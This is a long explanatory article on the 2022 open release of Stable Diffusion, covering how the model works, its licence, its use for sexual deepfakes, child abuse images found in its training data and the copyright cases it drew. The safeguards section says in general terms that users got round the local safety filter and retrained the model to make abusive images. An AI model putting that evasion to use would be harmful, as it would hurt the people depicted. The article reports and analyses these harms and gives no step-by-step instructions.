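# The August 2022 open release of Stable Diffusion and the debate over it

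## What was released in August 2022, by whom and on what terms

Stable Diffusion is an artificial intelligence model that turns a written description into an image. The British company Stability AI announced a release to researchers on 10 August 2022 and a public release on 22 August, which let anyone download the model for free and run it on their own computer. A university group in Munich and a researcher at the software company Runway led the technical work, and Stability AI supplied the computers. Disputes followed over sexual images of real people, artists' work in the training data and, in the US Congress, whether developers should give out such models at all.

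In the first stage of the release, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* directed researchers to request access through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand had access. The terms allowed only research use and forbade recipients to share the model, but the trade site ActuIA reported that it leaked onto the internet before the public release.

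The public release comprised four successive versions, 1.1 to 1.4. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended version 1.4, which had slightly more training than version 1.3, the one researchers had received. On the same day, the company opened a public test of DreamStudio, its website for running the model on Stability AI's computers. The High Court judgment in the picture agency Getty Images' London lawsuit, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), quotes Stability AI's figures for mid-October 2022: more than 1.5 million DreamStudio users and more than 200,000 downloads of the open version.

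### How the model works and why it fits on a home computer

People mainly downloaded a file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which turns several inputs into an output. The UK Judiciary's *Appendix A Glossary of Terms* (2025) defines a weight as a number that sets how strongly one input affects that output. Training starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the network produces what its engineers want. Version 1.4 is a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. Anyone who has the weights and the accompanying code can make images offline, without the training pictures or further contact with the developers.

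The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on images listed in parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image web addresses, each with a caption. The Hamburg non-profit LAION compiled the list from a public archive of the web and published it in March 2022. Anyone who trains on it must first download the images. For the later stages of training, the developers kept only images that an automatic predictor had scored as attractive.

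Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). To build an ordinary diffusion model, engineers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Rombach and colleagues applied this process to a compressed form of the picture, called its latent representation, instead of to its pixels.

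An autoencoder, a pair of networks that developers train beforehand, does the compression. Its encoder shrinks the picture and its decoder restores it. In Stable Diffusion 1.x the encoder reduces height and width eightfold. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each, or 16,384 numbers. The computationally heavy steps then work on one forty-eighth as many numbers.

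For a picture with latent $z$ and caption $y$, training picks a random noise level $t$, adds noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

This is the average squared difference between the noise added and the noise the network predicts. The term $\tau(y)$ is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses CLIP, an encoder already trained to match text with images.

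Making a new picture takes these steps:

1. The text encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers, and the software fills a 64 by 64 grid with random noise.
2. The network predicts the noise in the grid, given the prompt, and the software removes some of it. By default this happens 50 times. The prompt enters at every pass through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the grid draw on the words that matter most to it.
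3. At each pass the network also makes a prediction without the prompt. The software multiplies the difference between the two predictions, by 7.5 unless the user changes the setting, which pulls the picture harder towards the prompt.
4. The decoder turns the finished grid into a full-size picture in a single pass.

Rombach and colleagues wanted to reduce the computing needed to train image models. They noted that training the strongest pixel-based models could take a single high-end chip 150 to 1,000 days, and that much of this computing went into detail people barely notice. They compared different levels of compression using the same amount of computing. Training was slow with little or no compression, and at 32-fold compression quality stopped improving because too much information had been lost. Compression between 4-fold and 16-fold gave a good balance of speed and quality. In a test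 of filling in missing parts of pictures, the compressed versions ran at least 2.7 times as fast as the pixel version and produced better images. Their text-to-image model, with 1.45 billion weights, came within half a point of OpenAI's 6-billion-weight GLIDE on a standard measure of image quality.

Stability AI said the public version needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card, so people could run it on a good home gaming computer of 2022. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder and its chief executive at the time, described the model as a two-gigabyte file in the Weights & Biases interview *Emad Mostaque Stable Diffusion Stability AI and What's Next*.

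OpenAI kept the weights of DALL-E 2, the best-known image generator of that summer, private and ran the model on its own servers. Users needed an account and sent their prompts over the internet, so the company could refuse a prompt or suspend the user. Its filters blocked images of public figures and content it deemed too toxic, and ETCentric identified the absence of such filters as the one important difference in Stable Diffusion. The public download of Stable Diffusion did include a safety filter, but it ran on the user's machine, under the user's control. Stability AI could police DreamStudio much as OpenAI policed DALL-E 2, but it could not police people who ran their own copy of the model.

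### Who built it, who paid and who released it

The research predates Stability AI's involvement. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz and their professor, Björn Ommer, were in the CompVis group at LMU Munich. Patrick Esser, their only other co-author on the 2021 paper, was at Runway by the time of the release. A German federal ministry and the German Research Foundation supported the work. CompVis published a latent diffusion model with its weights in December 2021 and an updated one in April 2022. Both sides in the Getty case agreed that Stability AI was not responsible for that model.

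Stability AI paid for the computing that turned the method into Stable Diffusion. Under an agreement between Rombach and Mostaque, the company gave Rombach and a colleague access to a cluster of Amazon machines. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the technical description that accompanied the weights, lists 150,000 hours of use across 256 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 24 days if every chip ran continuously. In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer credited the extra computing power and training examples with making the model one of the most powerful of its kind. Stability AI also donated computing services to LAION. The launch announcement acknowledges unspecified "support" from EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers.

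Ommer later gave Stability AI less credit. He told Forbes, in remarks quoted in PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), that as far as he knew the company had not known of the work when his group created it, and had "jumped on this wagon only later on". Mostaque replied that Stability AI had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator in the first release, alongside LMU and Runway. Both accounts can be true if Ommer meant the 2021 method and Mostaque meant the 2022 model.

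Messages disclosed in the Getty case show the partners discussing whose release it would be. On 26 July 2022 Mostaque wrote that the model would be published on both CompVis's and Stability AI's pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code. He added that Esser and Rombach wanted the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. On 8 August Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, predicted that someone would use the open model without safeguards, "generate horrible things" and attribute them to Stable Diffusion. He suggested giving the academic model a different name to distinguish it from the company's filtered service. In the end the model and the service were both released as Stable Diffusion, the weights appeared only on CompVis's pages, and the licence restricted use.

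Runway published version 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI called it a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee posting as julien-c flagged the page and said Hugging Face did not know what agreement, if any, the two companies had. Runway's chief executive answered that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew the request.

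Stability AI's later descriptions of its role varied. *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), its submission to a congressional hearing in May 2023, describes the company as collaborating "with research partners" to release Stable Diffusion. Ten months later, the company responded to a request for comments on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. A footnote in that response, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), attributes the release of version 1.0 to CompVis and of 1.5 to Runway, and states that Stability AI became the model's exclusive developer with version 2.0, released in November 2022. The footnote accurately records whose pages hosted the files, but it fits poorly with the takedown request, in which the company had claimed version 1.5 as its property.

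The attribution affects who is responsible for the early versions. One of the safety commitments in Stability AI's *Stable Safety* covers versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which excludes all of Stable Diffusion 1.x. In the Getty case, the High Court found that the company had no direct liability for copies of versions 1.1 to 1.4 that people downloaded from CompVis's pages. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith reasoned that links from Stability AI's website only told people where the files were, and that funding or assisting the development was not enough either. The finding was narrow, because Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability AI was jointly liable with CompVis or Runway, and the company accepted that it had itself offered 1.x through an online interface for developers and 1.4 through DreamStudio. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*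 lists an appeal as pending.

### The licence

The public release came under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, where RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence". Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced the research-only terms with this licence on the day of the release. It lets anyone copy, modify, distribute and sublicense the model, train it further and sell services that use it. These permissions are free, and the licensors cannot revoke them. The licensors claim no rights in the images the model generates. Users are accountable for those images, and the licensors disclaim liability for damage as far as the law allows.

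In return, the user agrees not to use the model in eleven ways. The first five are breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, spreading verifiably false information with the aim of harming others, spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone, and defaming, disparaging or harassing people. Two more restrictions cover discrimination, and another covers the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The remaining three rule out medical advice, automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, and uses in policing, justice and migration such as predicting crime. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the licence adapts one written for the language model BLOOM. That is probably why these three restrictions fit a text model better than an image generator.

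None of the licence's use restrictions mentions sexual images, so sexual pictures of real people are covered only if they fall under the terms on harassment, defamation, personal information or illegality. The model card comes closer to covering them because it lists impersonating people without their consent as misuse, but its line on sexual content refers only to the consent of "the people who might see it", not of the person pictured. The licence permits commercial use, although the card describes the model as intended "for research purposes only" and the release notes advised against using the weights in products without further safety measures.

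Anyone who passes on the weights, or offers the model as an online service, must provide a copy of the licence and make its ban on certain uses an enforceable term of their own agreement with users. The same rule covers modified versions, including fine-tuned models (ones that someone has trained further on images they chose) and new models trained on the original's output to imitate it.

"Open weights" describes Stable Diffusion more accurately than "open source". On the day of the release the programmer Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, called the model "completely open source", and many others used the same phrase. The formal definition, kept by the Open Source Initiative, the usual authority on the term, does not allow a licence to exclude fields of use, and the eleven items do so. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, designed to be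 compatible with Stable Diffusion's licence, states that its own section on prohibited uses makes it "not a free software license".

The licence is hard to enforce. The copyright notice names Rombach, Esser and "contributors", so they would have to learn of a breach, identify the user and go to court. A person depicted in an abusive image is not a party to the licence. When the model runs on a private machine, no prompt or picture reaches anyone else, so nobody can tell whether the user is keeping to the terms. One paragraph reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, but the licensor can do neither to a file on a disconnected computer. Stability AI acknowledged the general problem in 2024, saying that upstream developers "may have limited visibility or control over downstream activity". The terms have more force against websites that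 host the model or fine-tuned versions of it, because those sites operate in public and have their own users to bind to the terms.

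## Sexual deepfakes and why the safeguards did not stop them

Before the public release, a leaked research copy of Stable Diffusion circulated on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users reportedly made pornographic pictures of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Two days after the release, the discussion site Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with the model. Its notice on one of them cited a rule against intimate media of people who had not consented.

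Such pictures are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces fakes of this kind back long before 2022, from Photoshop to the AI "nudification" programs that spread from 2017. The older tools took skill and time, or gave unconvincing results. OpenAI's closed model DALL-E 2 could make near-photographic pictures from April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion. Researchers got some sexual images past its filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of specific people on a large scale.

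### The safety filter

The safety filter in the public download, which Stability AI called the Safety Classifier, was a separate program that checked each finished picture and blanked out any it classified as sexual. It did not change the model's weights, so the model could still produce the images the filter was meant to catch. In October 2022, Javier Rando and colleagues found that the filter checked only for sexual content and did so unreliably.

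The other precautions were even weaker. The licence was almost impossible to enforce on private machines. Stability AI had tested the model with outside users before the release, but Kamachee and colleagues found no public report of red-teaming for NCII risks, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. They concluded that the safeguards offered "no substantial barrier to misuse".

### From base model to "nudify" app

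In the first weeks the victims were mostly celebrities, whose faces the model had learned from captioned photographs on the web. From September 2022, new fine-tuning methods let users train the model to reproduce a particular person's face from a handful of pictures, so anyone with photographs on social media or in a school yearbook could become a target. Other users fine-tuned the model on pornography, which made it better at generating sexual images in general.

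A fine-tuned version of a model is called a variant. Many variants are small add-on files called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which alter the base model's output without replacing its weights. People share variants mainly on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site specialising in image models that opened in November 2022. Developers build apps and websites on top of them. A customer of a "nudify" app uploads a photograph of someone and receives a sexual image, without handling a model or knowing which one the app runs. The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in September 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

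There are few base model developers and few large sharing sites, but many people modify models and many use the results. Kamachee and colleagues therefore think safeguards have the most effect when developers and sharing sites apply them.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) compared the rules of two sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, with what they hosted at the end of 2024. Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their explicit consent, yet it hosted almost 200 deepfake variants. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so a creator could stay within the rules by advertising a variant with innocent sample images. Civitai's ban on photorealistic depictions of minors worked better, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants designed to produce them.

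In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models made to reproduce the likenesses of real people. Users organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion 1.x could produce sexual images because its developers had trained it on web pictures that included pornography. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, showed that LAION-5B also contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

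Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared digital fingerprints of the listed images with databases of known abuse images, then searched for pictures similar to the matches and ran automatic classifiers. The researchers did not look at the material themselves. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where it could.

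404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The true number is probably higher. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that Thiel's team examined about 32 million entries, well under 1% of the list, and called the validated figure "a significant undercount".

The suspected instances make up roughly one entry in 1.8 million. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought they probably still influenced what image generators can produce, and stressed the renewed harm to victims whose pictures appear many times. The child-safety organisation Thorn, in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), called version 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" because its training data contained CSAM and because the developers had trained it on sexual images of adults alongside ordinary images of children.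 A model can combine things it has learned separately, so removing every abusive image from the list would not have removed the second danger. Thiel's counts cannot be used to separate the two effects. They also cover the whole list, whereas the developers of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of it.

LAION took its datasets offline at once, citing a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content". 404 Media reported that messages on LAION's public chat server showed its leaders had known CSAM might get into the data. In August 2024 LAION announced that it had deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected CSAM, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. 404 Media (2024) reported that the cleaned list was back online.

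Cleaning the list did not change models that developers had already trained on it. The Stanford group had recommended withdrawing models such as version 1.5, according to The Verge's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Runway removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024, but other people re-uploaded it from their own copies. In November 2024, Thorn wrote that models derived from version 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse. Around the same time, Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million monthly downloads of version 1.5 on Hugging Face, most of them presumably for ordinary purposes.

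### How much abuse traces back to Stable Diffusion

Overall counts of abuse have risen steeply, but they don't show which models people used. Kamachee and colleagues cite NCMEC figures in which reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Those reports cover every AI tool, and some concern text such as guides to grooming children. Two groups of researchers have found more direct evidence of which models were used, one by counting model variants and the other by examining images.

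Hawkins and colleagues collected every model variant on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some of the people targeted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. These totals include variants of base models other than Stable Diffusion, and not every variant was made to produce sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and far fewer "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, meaning sexual or otherwise explicit). But Civitai's rules gave creators a reason to leave such tags off, so the share intended for NCII could be much larger than the tags suggest.

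To see which base models people used, Hawkins and colleagues took a separate sample of 15,349 variants from the two sites. Each had "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in its name and had passed a minimum number of downloads. Flux is an open-weight image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The researchers labelled the variants by hand, using names and descriptions, and identified about 2,080 as deepfake models, 96% of which targeted women.

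Deepfake models made up 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants (810 models) and 29% of the Flux variants (1,271 models), even though Flux had been out for only a few months. Uploads to the "Celebrity" tag also jumped in the month Flux came out. By the end of 2024, Stable Diffusion was no longer the only important base for deepfake models and, on this evidence, not the fastest growing.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) draws on archived threads collected over 41 days from late January 2026 from a 4chan board where users ask each other for sexual images of particular people. After automatic classifiers sorted the files, 15,902 images and 8,203 videos remained. Hive AI, a commercial detector that estimates which model made a picture, attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family (the abstract gives 42.7% and the introduction 42.4%). Any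 bias in the detector would affect that figure, and the family includes later versions as well as the 2022 model. Most of the videos, 66.5%, came from Wan, an open-weight video model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Cui and colleagues also found that 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. They interpret this as a shift towards targeting people whom users know personally. Part of the difference must come from the choice of site, because the deepfake site in the earlier research accepted only celebrity targets. Even so, private individuals are now common victims on at least one large forum.

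### What happened when Stability AI filtered the training data

Stability AI tried a different kind of safeguard in November 2022, training version 2 on LAION images from which an automatic filter had removed adult content. Users cannot undo this filtering by switching to different software. With enough fine-tuning, though, they can still get the model to make sexual images, so the filtering makes abuse harder but not impossible.

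Kamachee and colleagues tested the effect by counting variants of three generations of the model on Civitai. The third was SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content in training data | Included | Filtered out | Not disclosed |
| Variants tagged NSFW | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
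| NSFW variants for each other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 28,000 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer NSFW variants than 1.x, which looks like a triumph for filtering. But it also had about 81 times fewer variants of every other kind. The fall in NSFW variants is the product of that general drop and the drop in the ratio:

$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199 \approx 81 \times \frac{0.49}{0.20}$$

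Among people who built on version 2, sexual variants were about two and a half times rarer relative to other variants. The factor of 81 reflects how few people built on version 2 at all. Searches for sexual images on Civitai showed an even wider gap, at least 179,345 results for 1.x against 128 for version 2, but version 2's unpopularity distorts that comparison too.

The filtering may have caused much of version 2's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW content". Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1, released in December 2022, and acknowledged that the earlier filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training pictures, which made ordinary portraits harder to produce. Other users complained that version 2 handled celebrities and artists' names badly, and Kamachee and colleagues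 say that changes in the model's design may also have contributed to its unpopularity.

If the filter did drive users away, it had a larger effect than the factor of two and a half, but the rest of that effect came from putting off legitimate users as well. Those who left could still download version 1.5 for free. So although the figures show that few people adapted version 2 to make sexual images, they do not show that people made fewer such images overall.

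The ratio rose to 0.69 with SDXL, higher than in the first generation. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on adult content after the backlash. That is plausible, but the company did not disclose what the training data contained in its technical report on SDXL, and a better image model would attract makers of pornography anyway. In all three generations, most NSFW variants do not depict a real person, so the counts track NCII only indirectly.

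### The class action over child abuse images

Stability AI's change of course is now at issue in a lawsuit. Three Tennessee teenagers filed the original *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in a federal court in California on 16 March 2026, suing only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok is a closed model. In July 2026 they amended the complaint to add Stability AI as a second defendant and two more plaintiffs, whose claims concern Grok.

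The claims against Stability AI come from the three original plaintiffs. They allege that a perpetrator made sexual images of them as minors with a phone app that "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR republished by Michigan Public. They also allege that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights despite knowing that the training data included CSAM, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. The complaint also alleges that Stability AI weakened the protections of version 2 because users disliked them, and that "nudify" apps multiplied as a result. NPR quoted the plaintiffs' lawyer, Annika Martin, as saying that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose profit instead.

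The plaintiffs are suing under a federal law for victims of child sexual exploitation, a federal trafficking law and state law. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing them, says they seek damages and a court order on behalf of everyone in the United States whose real childhood images were turned into sexual content through apps built on Stability AI's models. A parallel class covers people victimized through Grok.

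Stability AI told NPR that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety was not a top priority. The company said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and worked with civil society groups to strengthen them.

The 404 Media report on LAION's chat messages is about what LAION's leaders knew and does not prove what Stability AI knew in August 2022, which may matter to the defence. Stability AI has also attributed the 1.x releases to CompVis and Runway, so the plaintiffs may have to establish which version the app used and who was responsible for it.

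There is no known ruling yet on the claims against Stability AI. In a separate case, a group of women brought a proposed class action against xAI over Grok deepfakes. A federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer that case in September 2026, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

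## Artists' objections and the copyright cases

The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on web pictures that included the work of illustrators, painters and photographers. Many of these artists objected to the training itself, because they had not consented to it or been credited or paid. Some found that anyone could type their name into a prompt and get an imitation of their style. Artists who lived on commissions also feared losing customers to the model, whether or not its pictures resembled theirs.

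In a Stability AI company chat on 7 June 2022, eleven weeks before the public release, participants including Mostaque predicted that people would complain about unpaid use of their copyrighted work once they saw the model as a threat to their livelihoods. One of them wrote that "there is going to be a ton of noise over it", whatever the law turned out to be. The High Court judgment in the Getty case quotes the chat.

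Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter, became the best-known example of an artist whose work was imitated. In September 2022 Melissa Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review that his name appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that collected Stable Diffusion pictures, compared with around 2,000 or fewer each for Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci. Rutkowski told her he feared that within a year he would be unable to find his own work online among the imitations.

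Artists could check whether their work was in Stable Diffusion's training data, because LAION had published its list of image links. The website haveibeentrained.com let them search the list by name. OpenAI had published no such list for DALL-E 2, so artists could prove more in a complaint against Stable Diffusion, the more open model.

Copyright protects particular pictures, not style, so a new dragon in Rutkowski's manner infringes nothing unless it reproduces a substantial part of one of his paintings. This is the usual reply to objections about imitation, and it is a good legal answer, but it does not address his complaint about the use of his name and the number of imitations.

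AI companies in the United States defend their training by relying on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. An artist's lost income is not a separate wrong under copyright law, but it can count against the defendant when judges assess the market effect.

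US courts have not settled whether training is fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted the defence for training language models on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the AI company Ross Intelligence, which had copied material from the publisher Thomson Reuters to build its training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Ross had built a legal search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' own, so the makers of image generators can argue that their case is different.

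Willison was enthusiastic about the model, but wrote in August 2022 that he was more concerned with the morality of training on copyrighted pictures than with the legality.

### Opt-outs and the change in version 2

DeviantArt, an online gallery where artists post their work, launched an image generator based on Stable Diffusion in November 2022. By default, DeviantArt included its users' art in datasets for other companies. Users were furious, and DeviantArt reversed the default the same day, according to Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*. Artists still had to fill in a form to stop DeviantArt from using their work to train its own generator further.

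In December 2022 Stability AI said it would not train version 3 on any work that artists had opted out through haveibeentrained.com. Both companies' schemes relied on artists to find out about the training and object. An opt-out also could not change the copies of version 1.4 that people had already downloaded.

Version 2 responded much less to artists' names. Meyer wrote that users could no longer ask for pictures in Rutkowski's style. He thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI wanted to avoid lawsuits, though Mostaque was reportedly reluctant to discuss the motive. Mostaque said the company had not filtered the artists out of the training data, and that the difference came from how the software encoded text.

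His explanation fits the technical record. Stability AI trained version 2 from scratch with a new text encoder. If an artist's name is rare in an encoder's training data, the encoder gives the image network little information for imitating that artist, even when the network was trained on the artist's paintings. Version 2 therefore made it harder to imitate artists by name, but it did not address their consent to the use of their work in training.

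Users who complained about the change could go back to version 1.5, or fine-tune version 2 on a few of the artist's pictures.

### Is the downloadable file a copy?

An artist can sue the owner of a closed image generator over copies made during training and over the pictures it generates. Open weights also raise the question of whether the weights file is a copy of the works the model was trained on. If it is, every download makes another copy, and every site that hosts the file distributes copies of those works.

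Stability AI's publicity helped the artists here. Its release post described a file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". Mostaque spoke of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into two gigabytes, and the artists suing the company later included his remark in their complaint, according to Mondaq's *A Win for Visual Artists in the Copyright Battle*.

Taken literally, the claim is impossible. The weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4 take up 3.44 gigabytes, and the developers began training on a part of LAION-5B with about two billion images:

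$$\frac{3.44 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{images}} \approx 1.7\ \text{bytes per image}$$

The Stable Diffusion model file is far too small to be an archive of its training pictures. A single uncompressed pixel normally takes three bytes, and Professor Brox, an expert witness in the Getty case, put the LAION-5B dataset at about 220 terabytes when downloaded, or roughly 38,000 bytes per image.

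But 1.7 bytes per picture is only an average, and training does not divide the space equally. If the same picture appears many times in the data, the network may use some of its weights to memorise it. At 38,000 bytes each, a hundred memorised pictures would need less than four megabytes, or about 0.1 per cent of the file.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion would reproduce images from its training data. They took the 350,000 most duplicated images in that data and had the model generate 500 pictures from each image's caption. When many of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers compared those pictures with the original. They recovered near-copies of roughly a hundred training images.

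That is about one in 3,500 of the images most likely to be memorised, so the rate for an ordinary picture is probably much lower. The number is also a minimum, because the method misses any memorised picture that the model does not reproduce from its original caption.

The technical experts on both sides of the Getty case agreed that the model can produce nearly identical copies of training images, as well as pictures partly derived from one. In a February 2023 email, Joe Penna, a Stability AI employee, wrote that every model in development was "not releasable", giving copyright as a reason and mentioning copied logos and artworks.

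So the file holds recoverable versions of a few pictures and general patterns from the rest. For an artist, much depends on whether the model has memorised their own work, which most will find hard to show.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought the first copyright class action against image-generator companies in January 2023, in a federal court in California. They sued Stability AI, DeviantArt and Midjourney, which runs a closed image generator, and later added Runway.

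Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original claims in October 2023 but let the artists amend them. He wanted facts to support their allegation that the model contained compressed copies of their work, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. He allowed Andersen's claim against Stability AI over copying for training to proceed. She had not listed which of her works the company used, but had pointed to the results for her name on haveibeentrained.com. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023) explains that Orrick considered those results enough at that stage to infer that the training data included her registered works.

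The artists' amended complaint cited research on recovering training images and Mostaque's remark about compression. It argued that the model is itself an infringing copy and that anyone who distributes it distributes the artists' works. In his order of 12 August 2024, Orrick noted that both theories depend on whether the works are "contained, in some manner," in Stable Diffusion, and held that the artists had alleged enough to proceed. He wrote that it did not matter at this stage if the works existed there only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability*, 2024).

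Orrick also let the artists pursue claims that Stability AI and Runway induced users to infringe. He found it plausible that the model "was created to facilitate that infringement by design", in a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Stability AI blamed any reproduction of training images on a glitch, and Orrick left that dispute for later.

The artists lost their claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. Sookman (2024) explains that Orrick considered the unjust enrichment claims pre-empted by federal copyright law. Midjourney still faces claims under the Lanham Act, a trade mark law that also covers false suggestions of endorsement. Unlike copyright law, it may give the artists a remedy for the use of their names.

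The August 2024 order was a limited victory for the artists because it decided only a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Orrick has not found that Stable Diffusion contains anyone's work or ruled on fair use.

He is unlikely to do either soon. On 28 September 2026 he gave the artists more time, over Stability AI's objection, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The first expert reports are now due on 8 December 2026. At a hearing on 29 September 2027 he will consider whether the artists can represent a wider class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date, but wrote that he does not expect to allow further delays.

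### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers, broadcasters and advertisers, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the model. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim that the model's output infringed its copyright, since Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the images.

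Most of Getty's remaining copyright case concerned the model weights. UK law forbids people to import or distribute an "infringing copy" of a work if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article qualifies if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights qualified because making them required copying its photographs, though it did not claim that the weights contained the photographs.

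Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She agreed with Getty that an infringing copy can be intangible, so a downloaded file could be one. But she held that an article cannot be an infringing copy unless it has contained a copy at some point. She drew on a 2004 case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second when it held the copied data. She found that the weights had never held any of Getty's pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

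Getty's lawyers had warned that companies could avoid copyright by copying works abroad and importing the results. Smith answered that Parliament could not have intended the rule to cover a model that is not itself a copy.

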